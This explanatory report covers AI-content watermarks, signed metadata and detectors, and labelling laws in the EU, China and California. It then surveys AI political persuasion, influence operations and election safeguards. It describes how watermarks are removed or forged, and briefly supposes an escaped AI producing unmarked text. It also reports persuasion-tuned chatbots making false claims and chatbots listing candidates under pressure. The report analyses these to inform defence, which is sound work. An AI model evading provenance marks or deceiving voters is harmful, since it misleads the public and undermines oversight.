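A company can attach a signed record to a file, hide a statistical pattern called a watermark in the content itself, or train a classifier to detect traces that AI leaves behind. Signed records and watermarks only work if whoever runs the AI model adds them. A classifier can be used without that cooperation, but it has no deliberate mark to detect.

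### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Companies call the records Content Credentials. Some cameras and photo editors add them too.

Suppose an AI image generator makes a picture of a flooded street. It writes a short record of how and when it made the picture. It then adds a hash of the picture to the record, the same kind of digital fingerprint that Anthropic uses in its ledger of software flaws. Finally, it signs the record with a secret key that only the generator's company holds.

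Anyone can check the signature with the company's public certificate. If someone has changed the picture, its hash no longer matches the record, and if someone has changed the record, the signature is no longer valid. An honest editor can add a new signed record for each change, so the file contains a history of its edits.

The signature shows who signed the record, but not whether the record is true. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its cameras after a photographer got one to sign an image it had not taken.

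The record is also easy to lose, because it is stored in the file alongside the picture. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among the ways it can be lost. Most genuine pictures don't have a record either, so a missing one is almost no evidence of whether a picture is AI-generated.

### How a watermark biases word choice

Text that people copy and paste can't carry a signed record, so developers hide a pattern, called a watermark, in the words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random, and the watermark influences that draw.

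*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple way to mark a model's text. Before the model picks each word, a program combines a secret key with the preceding words to produce a number, and uses that number to divide the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. It then raises the scores of the favoured words by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often. The favoured words change with the preceding words, so the program might favour "overcast" over "grey" after "cold and", but "grey" over "overcast" after "wet and".

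Someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the favoured words in a text. The test, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) sets it out, is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words, G is the number of favoured words among them, and γ (gamma) is the share of favoured words expected by chance. The result, z, is how many standard deviations G is above the number expected by chance.

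Suppose γ is 0.5 and 65% of the words in a 200-word text are favoured. About 100 favoured words would be expected by chance, but the text has 130, which gives a z of about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. A 50-word text with the same 65% contains too little evidence, because its z is only about 2.1 and roughly one unmarked text in 60 would reach that.

This scheme slightly distorts the model's writing, because the model sometimes picks a favoured word over one it would otherwise have chosen. Favouring those words more strongly makes the mark easier to detect but the writing worse.

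### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text, which Gemini has used since 2024, avoids most of that distortion. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a knockout tournament between candidate words. The model draws the candidates using its normal probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. The secret key and the previous four tokens then give each word a score of 0 or 1. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to another round with new scores, until one word remains. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing a billion candidates, but a mathematical shortcut makes that unnecessary.

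The simplest case has one round, two candidates and two words, "overcast" and "grey", that the model considers equally likely. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "grey" can win only when both candidates are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time. "Overcast" therefore appears 75% of the time in that sentence. In another sentence the scores may be reversed. Across many sentences each word still appears half the time, as it would without a watermark. But the words the model writes score 1 about 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, and a detector with the key can measure the difference.

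If only one word can come next, every candidate in the tournament is that word, so the tournament adds no watermark signal. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the phrase "Isaac Newton's Principia", which only "Mathematica" can follow.

There is good evidence that this watermark doesn't harm prose. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found almost no difference between the two groups in the rates of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version on two open-weight models. On prose, adding the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On programming problems, one model's success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points and the other's did not measurably fall.

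Detection worked less well. Nemecek and colleagues set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and 56–59% at 400 tokens. It did little better than chance on code, where more than a quarter of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. A trained detector might do better than the simple averaging method used in this test, and Google and Anthropic may use different settings in their own products.

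Outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that its model is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine without the key whether Claude Fable 5.1 was watermarked, as Anthropic says it is. Ten versions of a published test found nothing. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that was missing from two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time, but Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to break the study's own rules. One of the other two models developed a similar pattern after Anthropic began watermarking it, which suggests a watermark. However, an open-weight model with no watermark also produced a shift as large as Fable's.

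### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier learns from examples of human and AI content, so it can check AI output that has no watermark. The newsletter platform Substack has added a text classifier from the company Pangram, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

Tools that detect AI-generated text have a mixed record. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy. The same year, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, probably because a limited vocabulary makes text more predictable. Newer tools can be much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram almost never flagged longer passages written by people. But classifiers rely on differences between human and machine writing, and Dathathri and colleagues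 warn that these differences may shrink as models improve.

Detectors for images, audio and video are also less accurate on unfamiliar material. When Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, a standard measure of their accuracy was 45–50% lower than on older test sets.

If AI content is rare, many of an accurate detector's flags will still be false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts, or 200, are AI-made. A detector that catches 95% of them finds 190. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, it raises 98 false alarms. Only 190 of its 288 flags, about 66%, are then correct.

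| AI-made share of posts | AI posts caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 20% | 95% | 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 39% | 1% | 44% |

The last row uses the detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured for 200-token passages. At that rate, most people whose posts were flagged would not have used AI.

As with Fable 5's safety classifiers, reducing false alarms when detecting AI-generated content means missing more of it. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes auditing marks with a separate limit on each kind of error. The right limits depend on the consequences of a flag. A one-in-three error rate might be tolerable if a flag only sends a post to a human reviewer, but not if it gets a student expelled.

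### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-detectable marks on the audio, images, video and text those systems generate.

The Act also requires people who use AI professionally to visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people, places, objects or events. They must also visibly label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That review must include fact-checking, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The maximum fine is the same as under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

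Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require someone who posts a deepfake from a personal account to label it. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. For most content, it requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains.

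Companies that sign the code must also provide a detector, normally for free. They can limit text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Someone checking a picture may currently have to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, the companies must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable marker that shows which detector to use.

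About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta signed too, although it had rejected the EU's code for general-purpose models a year earlier. In September, the European Commission's list of signatories did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The law also applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to show that their own measures are adequate.

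The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code from the marking duty, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Poor detection on code is therefore less of a legal problem than Nemecek and colleagues suggest, since they assume the duty covers code. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rules, so there has been little time to see whether they do.

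### Claude's watermark outside Europe

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from new Claude models, using a version of SynthID-Text. It has since added the watermark to older models. The company said it applied the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region".

Raschka questioned this, because the watermark is applied only while the model is writing and Anthropic could in principle switch it on just for European users. A reader replied that Anthropic can't know where text will end up. The AI Act also covers foreign companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. Whichever reason mattered more, a European rule has changed what Claude's users receive in countries without such a rule. Anthropic says it is still considering other approaches, so this could change.

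Many users were unhappy. Nemecek and colleagues describe reports of cancelled subscriptions and a removal tool that received more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Some users feared that the watermark would identify them. Anthropic says it contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and the published SynthID-Text method doesn't embed any either. But a company could identify customers by giving each one a different key and checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues argue that only an independent audit of the keys could rule this out, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

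Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for some business customers and for groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, so an ordinary reader can't use it to check a suspicious article. But restricting access also makes the mark harder to remove, because a forger with a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. AI services must put a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must then check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it, they label the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares it AI-made, and as suspected AI-generated when there is no declaration but they detect traces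 of AI.

The Chinese rules let users request output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The AI service must then keep a record for at least six months. That record could help the authorities trace critics as well as fraudsters.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls the two laws "very similar", but California's covers only images, video and audio. California's law requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden provenance information in their output, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day in violation counts separately.

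| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Covers text | Yes, but the code exempts very short text | Yes | No |
| Hidden mark | Metadata and a watermark for most content under the code | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Required in images, video and audio |
| Visible label | Professional users label deepfakes and some public-interest text | AI services and platforms label content | Providers offer users the option |
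| Platforms | Encouraged to keep metadata | Must check for marks and label content | Must show provenance data from January 2027 |

The EU, Chinese and Californian rules differ most in what they require of platforms. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, and that it is unclear who would be liable if an unmarked deepfake spread widely. China requires platforms to look for marks. California's rules will also bar large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards.

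### Ways around the marks

A user who downloads an open-weight model controls the software that picks each word, so they can turn off a watermark. When Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, users could remove its watermark by deleting one line of code.

Developers can train a model so that its weights produce the mark identifying its output as AI-generated. An early draft of the EU code suggested this for open-weight models, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final code only encourages it, because Article 50 applies to complete AI systems rather than to models. Building the mark into the weights would stop casual users from removing it, but someone with the weights could train the model further until the mark faded.

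Rewriting the text is an even easier way to get around a text watermark. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a test in which paraphrasing removed the SynthID mark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it. Light editing may leave enough marked words for the watermark to be detected, but another AI model can rewrite a whole article in seconds for almost no money.

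The exemption for short text matters because many social media posts are under 150 words. A platform could partly make up for this by testing an account's posts together. Under the simple 2023 scheme, twenty 50-word posts with 65% favoured words would together have a z-score of about 9.5, compared with 2.1 for one post. But the platform would need access to the detector from the company whose model wrote the posts, and the account's owner could mix in posts from other models.

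People can also misuse a mark to discredit someone. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a trade-off in which marks that survive editing are easier to exploit in forgeries. For example, someone could ask Claude for a harmless essay, insert a racist sentence and publish the result as Claude's work. The rest of the essay would still carry the watermark. Anthropic therefore presents a match only as a sign that Claude was probably involved at some point.

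### What platforms do with marked content

Audits from 2025 suggest that platforms often ignored marks already on AI-generated content. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't look.

*Indicator*, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same year. It posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several major platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own AI tools.

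Both audits took place before Article 50 applied, so labelling may have improved. They also covered only a small sample of what people upload. But they tested platforms that had publicly supported content labelling, so the results are a poor sign for voluntary commitments.

### Whether labels change belief

Labelling content as AI-generated can reduce trust in it even when it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the UK. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect.

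Labeling political arguments as AI-generated may not make them less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written the messages did not significantly reduce that effect, even though most readers believed the label. Their response is reasonable if they were judging the arguments rather than the author.

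A fake video can influence people even when they know it is fake. In experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), people watched deepfake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging guilt, including some who believed a warning that it was fake.

Labels on some content can also make unlabelled content look more trustworthy. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found this with fact-checking warnings. People were willing to share about 30% of false headlines when no headlines carried warnings. When some did, they were willing to share 16% of the false headlines with a warning and 36% of those without one.

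Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) found a similar side effect for AI labels in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Labels made false claims illustrated with AI images less believable, as intended. But they also made true claims with AI images less believable, and false claims with ordinary photographs more believable.

These side effects are a serious problem when labelling is patchy. If platforms label 30% of AI images, viewers who take a missing label as a sign of authenticity will be wrong about the other 70%. People can also deceive viewers with a real photograph from a different war, which no AI detector should flag.

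Design helps people notice labels. When the EU tested its official icons in several countries, versions with a clear word such as "modified" worked better than the icon alone. But a label also has to affect what people believe, and the experiments on belief suggest that stating what is false would do this better than stating that AI was involved.

### The effect on catastrophic harm

Marking does almost nothing against biological and cyber attacks. Instructions for growing a virus work just as well with a watermark, and the EU's marking duty doesn't cover source code. An AI system that escaped with a copy of its own weights could also generate text without a watermark, because the sampling software, not the weights, usually adds it.

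Marks could do more against large-scale deception. Suppose, to take a made-up figure, that 60% of deceptive AI videos come from companies that mark their output. If platforms label 30% of those, as in the *Indicator* audit, 18% of all deceptive AI videos carry a label. Even if every label worked perfectly, the other 82% would reach viewers unlabelled, and some people who made the labelled videos would switch to open-weight models. Better labelling by platforms could raise the labelled share to at most 60%.

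The most dangerous deceivers are also the most likely to switch to models that don't watermark their output. Someone making a joke video may use whichever app is convenient, but an intelligence service can run its own model. Watermarks may still help investigators link a careless influence campaign to a particular company's model. The company could then look for the accounts behind it.

Labels also have to appear quickly. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and US share prices briefly fell before officials denied there had been an explosion. A label added an hour later would have done little to help traders who had already sold.

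Signing genuine messages seems more useful against the worst cases than marking AI-generated ones. A finance ministry could sign its emergency announcements, and broadcasters and banks could refuse to act on unsigned ones. This would work whichever AI model a forger used, and it wouldn't rely on the public to notice a label. It would fail if someone stole the ministry's signing key or a broadcaster skipped the check, so a newsroom should still phone the ministry before reporting that the banks will close.

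## Protecting elections and public debate from manipulation

A digital signature can show that a message came from the finance ministry, but much political manipulation involves no forged message. For example, a chatbot can argue with a voter for ten minutes, or thousands of fake social media accounts can agree with each other. Researchers have measured fairly well what such chatbots can do, but they know much less about the fake accounts.

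### What a conversation with a chatbot does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments so far. Almost 77,000 British adults took part for a small fee. They rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

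The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average setup moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4.5 were about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the original change.

Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values did worse still. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The common fear of individually targeted propaganda therefore has little support so far.

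Training for persuasion made a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about six points to nine, which matched a much larger commercial model. Because open-weight models can be downloaded and run privately, a propagandist could do the same without an account at any AI company.

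The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling one model to invent evidence led it to make more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

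*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations moved support for the candidate by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature*. The effect was more than ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where voters probably had weaker loyalties.

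Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Extra share who would vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
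| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are much less precise. The effect for Trzaskowski, for example, could plausibly be anywhere between 4.5 and 14.4 points. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

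### Why a campaign may get less

These effects are large compared with those of political advertising, which Vargiu and Nai say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But participants in the experiments were paid and had little to distract them, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. Few people choose to spend nine minutes discussing pensions with an AI, and those who do may already follow politics closely and have firm views.

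Suppose a state has a million voters and 2% of them talk to a chatbot that supports one candidate. If the conversations raised the candidate's share of the vote among those people by two percentage points, the candidate would gain 400 votes. If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, the gain would be about 130. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by winning Florida by 537 votes, so small effects can occasionally decide an election. But the rival would probably have a chatbot too, and their effects would partly cancel out.

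Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaigning. They also estimated that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods far more easily.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. A covert operator would hide this, which might make the chatbot more effective, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

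### Crowds of invented people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Science*, January 2026) describes a different threat, in which a swarm of many AI agents runs social media accounts with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue a common goal, vary what they write, and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. A swarm can avoid posting the same text at the same time, which often exposed older networks of fake accounts.

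A swarm of AI-run accounts can mislead people without making false claims. People judge which opinions are normal partly by how many others seem to hold them. If 300 fake accounts posing as residents of a town chat about football and the weather for months, and then all start criticising the election office, real residents may conclude that their neighbours no longer trust it.

The argument about AI swarms concerns what they could do, and no field measurement of a swarm's effect on an election supports it. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms a plausible near-future escalation and says their full capabilities are still emerging.

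### Covert operations in 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it banned ChatGPT accounts used by a Russian and an Iranian influence operation. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

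In their most successful stunt, the Russians said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. At least one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish outlet covered it and that a far-right member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The scale runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

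The Russians did little of their work with AI. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. The Iranians gained more from it. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments, however, attracted almost no attention.

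OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an earlier Russian campaign. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the campaign promoted a self-styled expert institute and rated only at the lower end of Category 3. All these cases come from one company's customers, so they leave out operators who run open-weight models on their own machines.

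### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

The court acted after the president declassified intelligence documents. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. They also described a man who had allegedly paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, though Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The documents compared these methods with Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove that Russia directed the campaign. The Romanian outlet Snoop then reported that tax officials had traced one influencer campaign that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.

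In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged coup plot and described a wider Russian campaign. He denies wrongdoing. The published evidence of covert promotion and hidden money is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many votes they changed. It also does not show that AI played an important role.

### Chatbots in the 2026 US midterms

The best-documented AI problem in the midterms was accidental errors in answers to voters' questions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, a study that put common voter questions to seven AI services. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About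 a third of Claude's answers were out of date or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Questions in Spanish got no usable answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

McQue (2026) reported these results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots. All five first declined to recommend candidates, but four listed candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter after NPR's testers said they were in a hurry or pressed again. Anthropic replied that part of the nonprofit's study had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit said its own comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026)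 summarises the NPR article.

Other tests produced different error rates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) judged that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter. In a May study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The studies asked different questions and counted errors differently, so these figures don't show whether chatbots improved between May and October.

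Chatbots did better against deliberate falsehoods, debunking them about three-quarters of the time in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). One expert thought a teacher would be delighted to see that result from students with a search engine.

None of these studies measured whether anyone missed a deadline or changed a vote. Random mistakes would hurt all parties roughly equally, but an attacker who could make chatbots give wrong dates only in one party's strongholds would be far more dangerous. Political operatives already write web pages hoping that chatbots will repeat them.

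### Exposing foreign operations

France set up an agency called Viginum in 2021 to detect foreign manipulation online, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency followed in 2022. Analysts look for accounts or websites that act together, trace who runs them and publish the evidence. Platforms can then remove the accounts, and journalists can avoid repeating their claims.

Some experimental evidence supports naming the source of misinformation. Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed Americans election misinformation from RT, a Russian state channel. A label disclosing RT's state funding could reduce the misinformation's effect, but only if the label was too prominent to miss.

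Exposure does less to stop the operators. In February 2024, the French agency Viginum exposed a network of 193 websites that spread Russian propaganda in several languages, and the network later added sites for many more countries. Such an agency also has to find the operation in time, can do little about domestic manipulation, and depends on political support. In 2025 the United States disbanded the FBI's foreign influence task force and closed the State Department's equivalent office.

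### Duties on platforms

Platforms can see things that outsiders can't, such as whether a thousand accounts log in from the same few devices. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok over the Romanian election 11 days after its annulment.

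In March 2022, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Caesmann and colleagues (2024) compared Twitter users in countries with and without the ban. Users who had interacted with the two outlets posted less pro-Russian material after the ban, but returned to their earlier level within two weeks. Other pro-Russian accounts had become more active and replaced the content the outlets had supplied.

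People can get around the removal of one outlet more easily than a sustained effort to remove fake accounts, so this result may understate what platforms could achieve. But rules for platforms don't cover people who forward messages privately, and the EU's strictest rules don't apply to smaller services.

### Laws against deceptive election media

More than two dozen US states either ban deepfakes of candidates or require a disclosure, usually in the weeks before a vote. South Korea bans them in campaigning for the 90 days before an election, and its election commission had hundreds taken down before the 2024 parliamentary vote. The number of removals doesn't show whether voters would have believed the videos.

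American courts have been hostile to the broader laws. California passed two in 2024, one requiring large platforms to block or label deceptive election content and the other letting people sue over it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post, and the second because it violated free speech. The lead plaintiff had made a parody of a Harris campaign advert, which illustrates how hard it is to ban deception without also banning satire.

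Narrower rules have worked better. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million under rules on caller identification, and the phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. A jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. The penalties came months after the primary, and they would not deter an operator in Saint Petersburg, Russia.

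### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A swarm of AI-run accounts depends on its operator being able to open many accounts cheaply. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose "personhood credentials" that would let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. A government office or company checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. When they join a website, their phone uses cryptography to prove that it holds a valid credential and creates a different pseudonym for each site. The site can then check that the person has no other account there, but two sites can't tell whether their accounts belong to the same person.

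No field trial has tested whether personhood credentials reduce political manipulation. The nearest precedent, a South Korean rule, had discouraging results. From 2007, it required users of large websites to verify their identity before posting. The government's own study found that the share of abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of one company, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down the next year. A personhood credential would hold much less personal data, but the Korean result suggests that people may not behave better after proving they are real.

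Real people can also sell their credentials. If renting one costs $20 a year, credentials for 25,000 accounts would cost $500,000 a year, which is too much for a lone troublemaker but cheap for a state. Credentials also wouldn't have stopped the paid influencers in Romania or the unwitting researchers in Latin America, because they were all real people. People without documents or a modern phone could be shut out of online debate.

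### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Advance warnings, often called "prebunking", show people a manipulation technique before someone uses it on them. In the best-known field test, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short YouTube adverts, which cost about five cents per view, to explain techniques such as emotional language and false choices. Within a day, viewers were about five percentage points better than a control group at recognising the technique in a headline.

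Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that text and video warnings about manipulation could work for about a month, that the effect of games wore off faster, and that a reminder helped. An election agency would therefore need to run its warnings shortly before the vote and repeat them.

The effects of longer courses seem to last longer. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with more than 13,000 teenagers in the Indian state of Bihar. Those who took four classroom sessions on misinformation were still better at telling true claims from false ones four months later, and their parents improved as well. Such courses need teachers and time, and they can't help with a rumour that has just appeared.

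Some training in spotting misinformation mainly makes people more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of prebunking games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. A population that doubts everything is also easy to manipulate. Learning to spot tricks also gives little protection against the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which persuaded people with long lists of plausible facts.

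AI can also help reduce false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop persisted two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. But as with the political chatbots, committed believers may never start the conversation.

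### Paper ballots and audits

An attacker who can't persuade enough voters could try to alter the vote count, or claim that someone else altered it. A risk-limiting audit protects against both by checking a random sample of paper ballots.

Suppose machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%. Auditors start with a score of 1. They draw ballots at random, multiply the score by 1.1 for each vote for A and by 0.9 for each vote for B, and stop when it reaches 20. If A didn't win, the score has at most a one-in-20 chance of reaching 20. If the reported result is right, auditors need about 600 ballots on average, however many people voted. With a margin of two points, the multipliers are 1.02 and 0.98, and the average rises to about 15,000. If the score never reaches 20, officials count every ballot by hand.

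Colorado has run these audits statewide since 2017. In 2020 Georgia chose to audit the presidential race, which was so close that officials counted all five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Biden had won. The evidence for audits is unusually strong because it rests on mathematics rather than on how voters behave, and the paper ballots can be checked again if someone challenges the result later. The method requires officials to keep the ballots secure and voters to check what a machine prints for them.

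An audit can't fix a campaign that voters found unfair, or persuade people who don't want to believe it. Romania already used paper ballots, and its court ordered a recount and confirmed the first-round result, then annulled the election four days later. After Georgia's hand count, most Republicans nationwide still told pollsters that Biden had not won legitimately.

### Whether the threat is overstated

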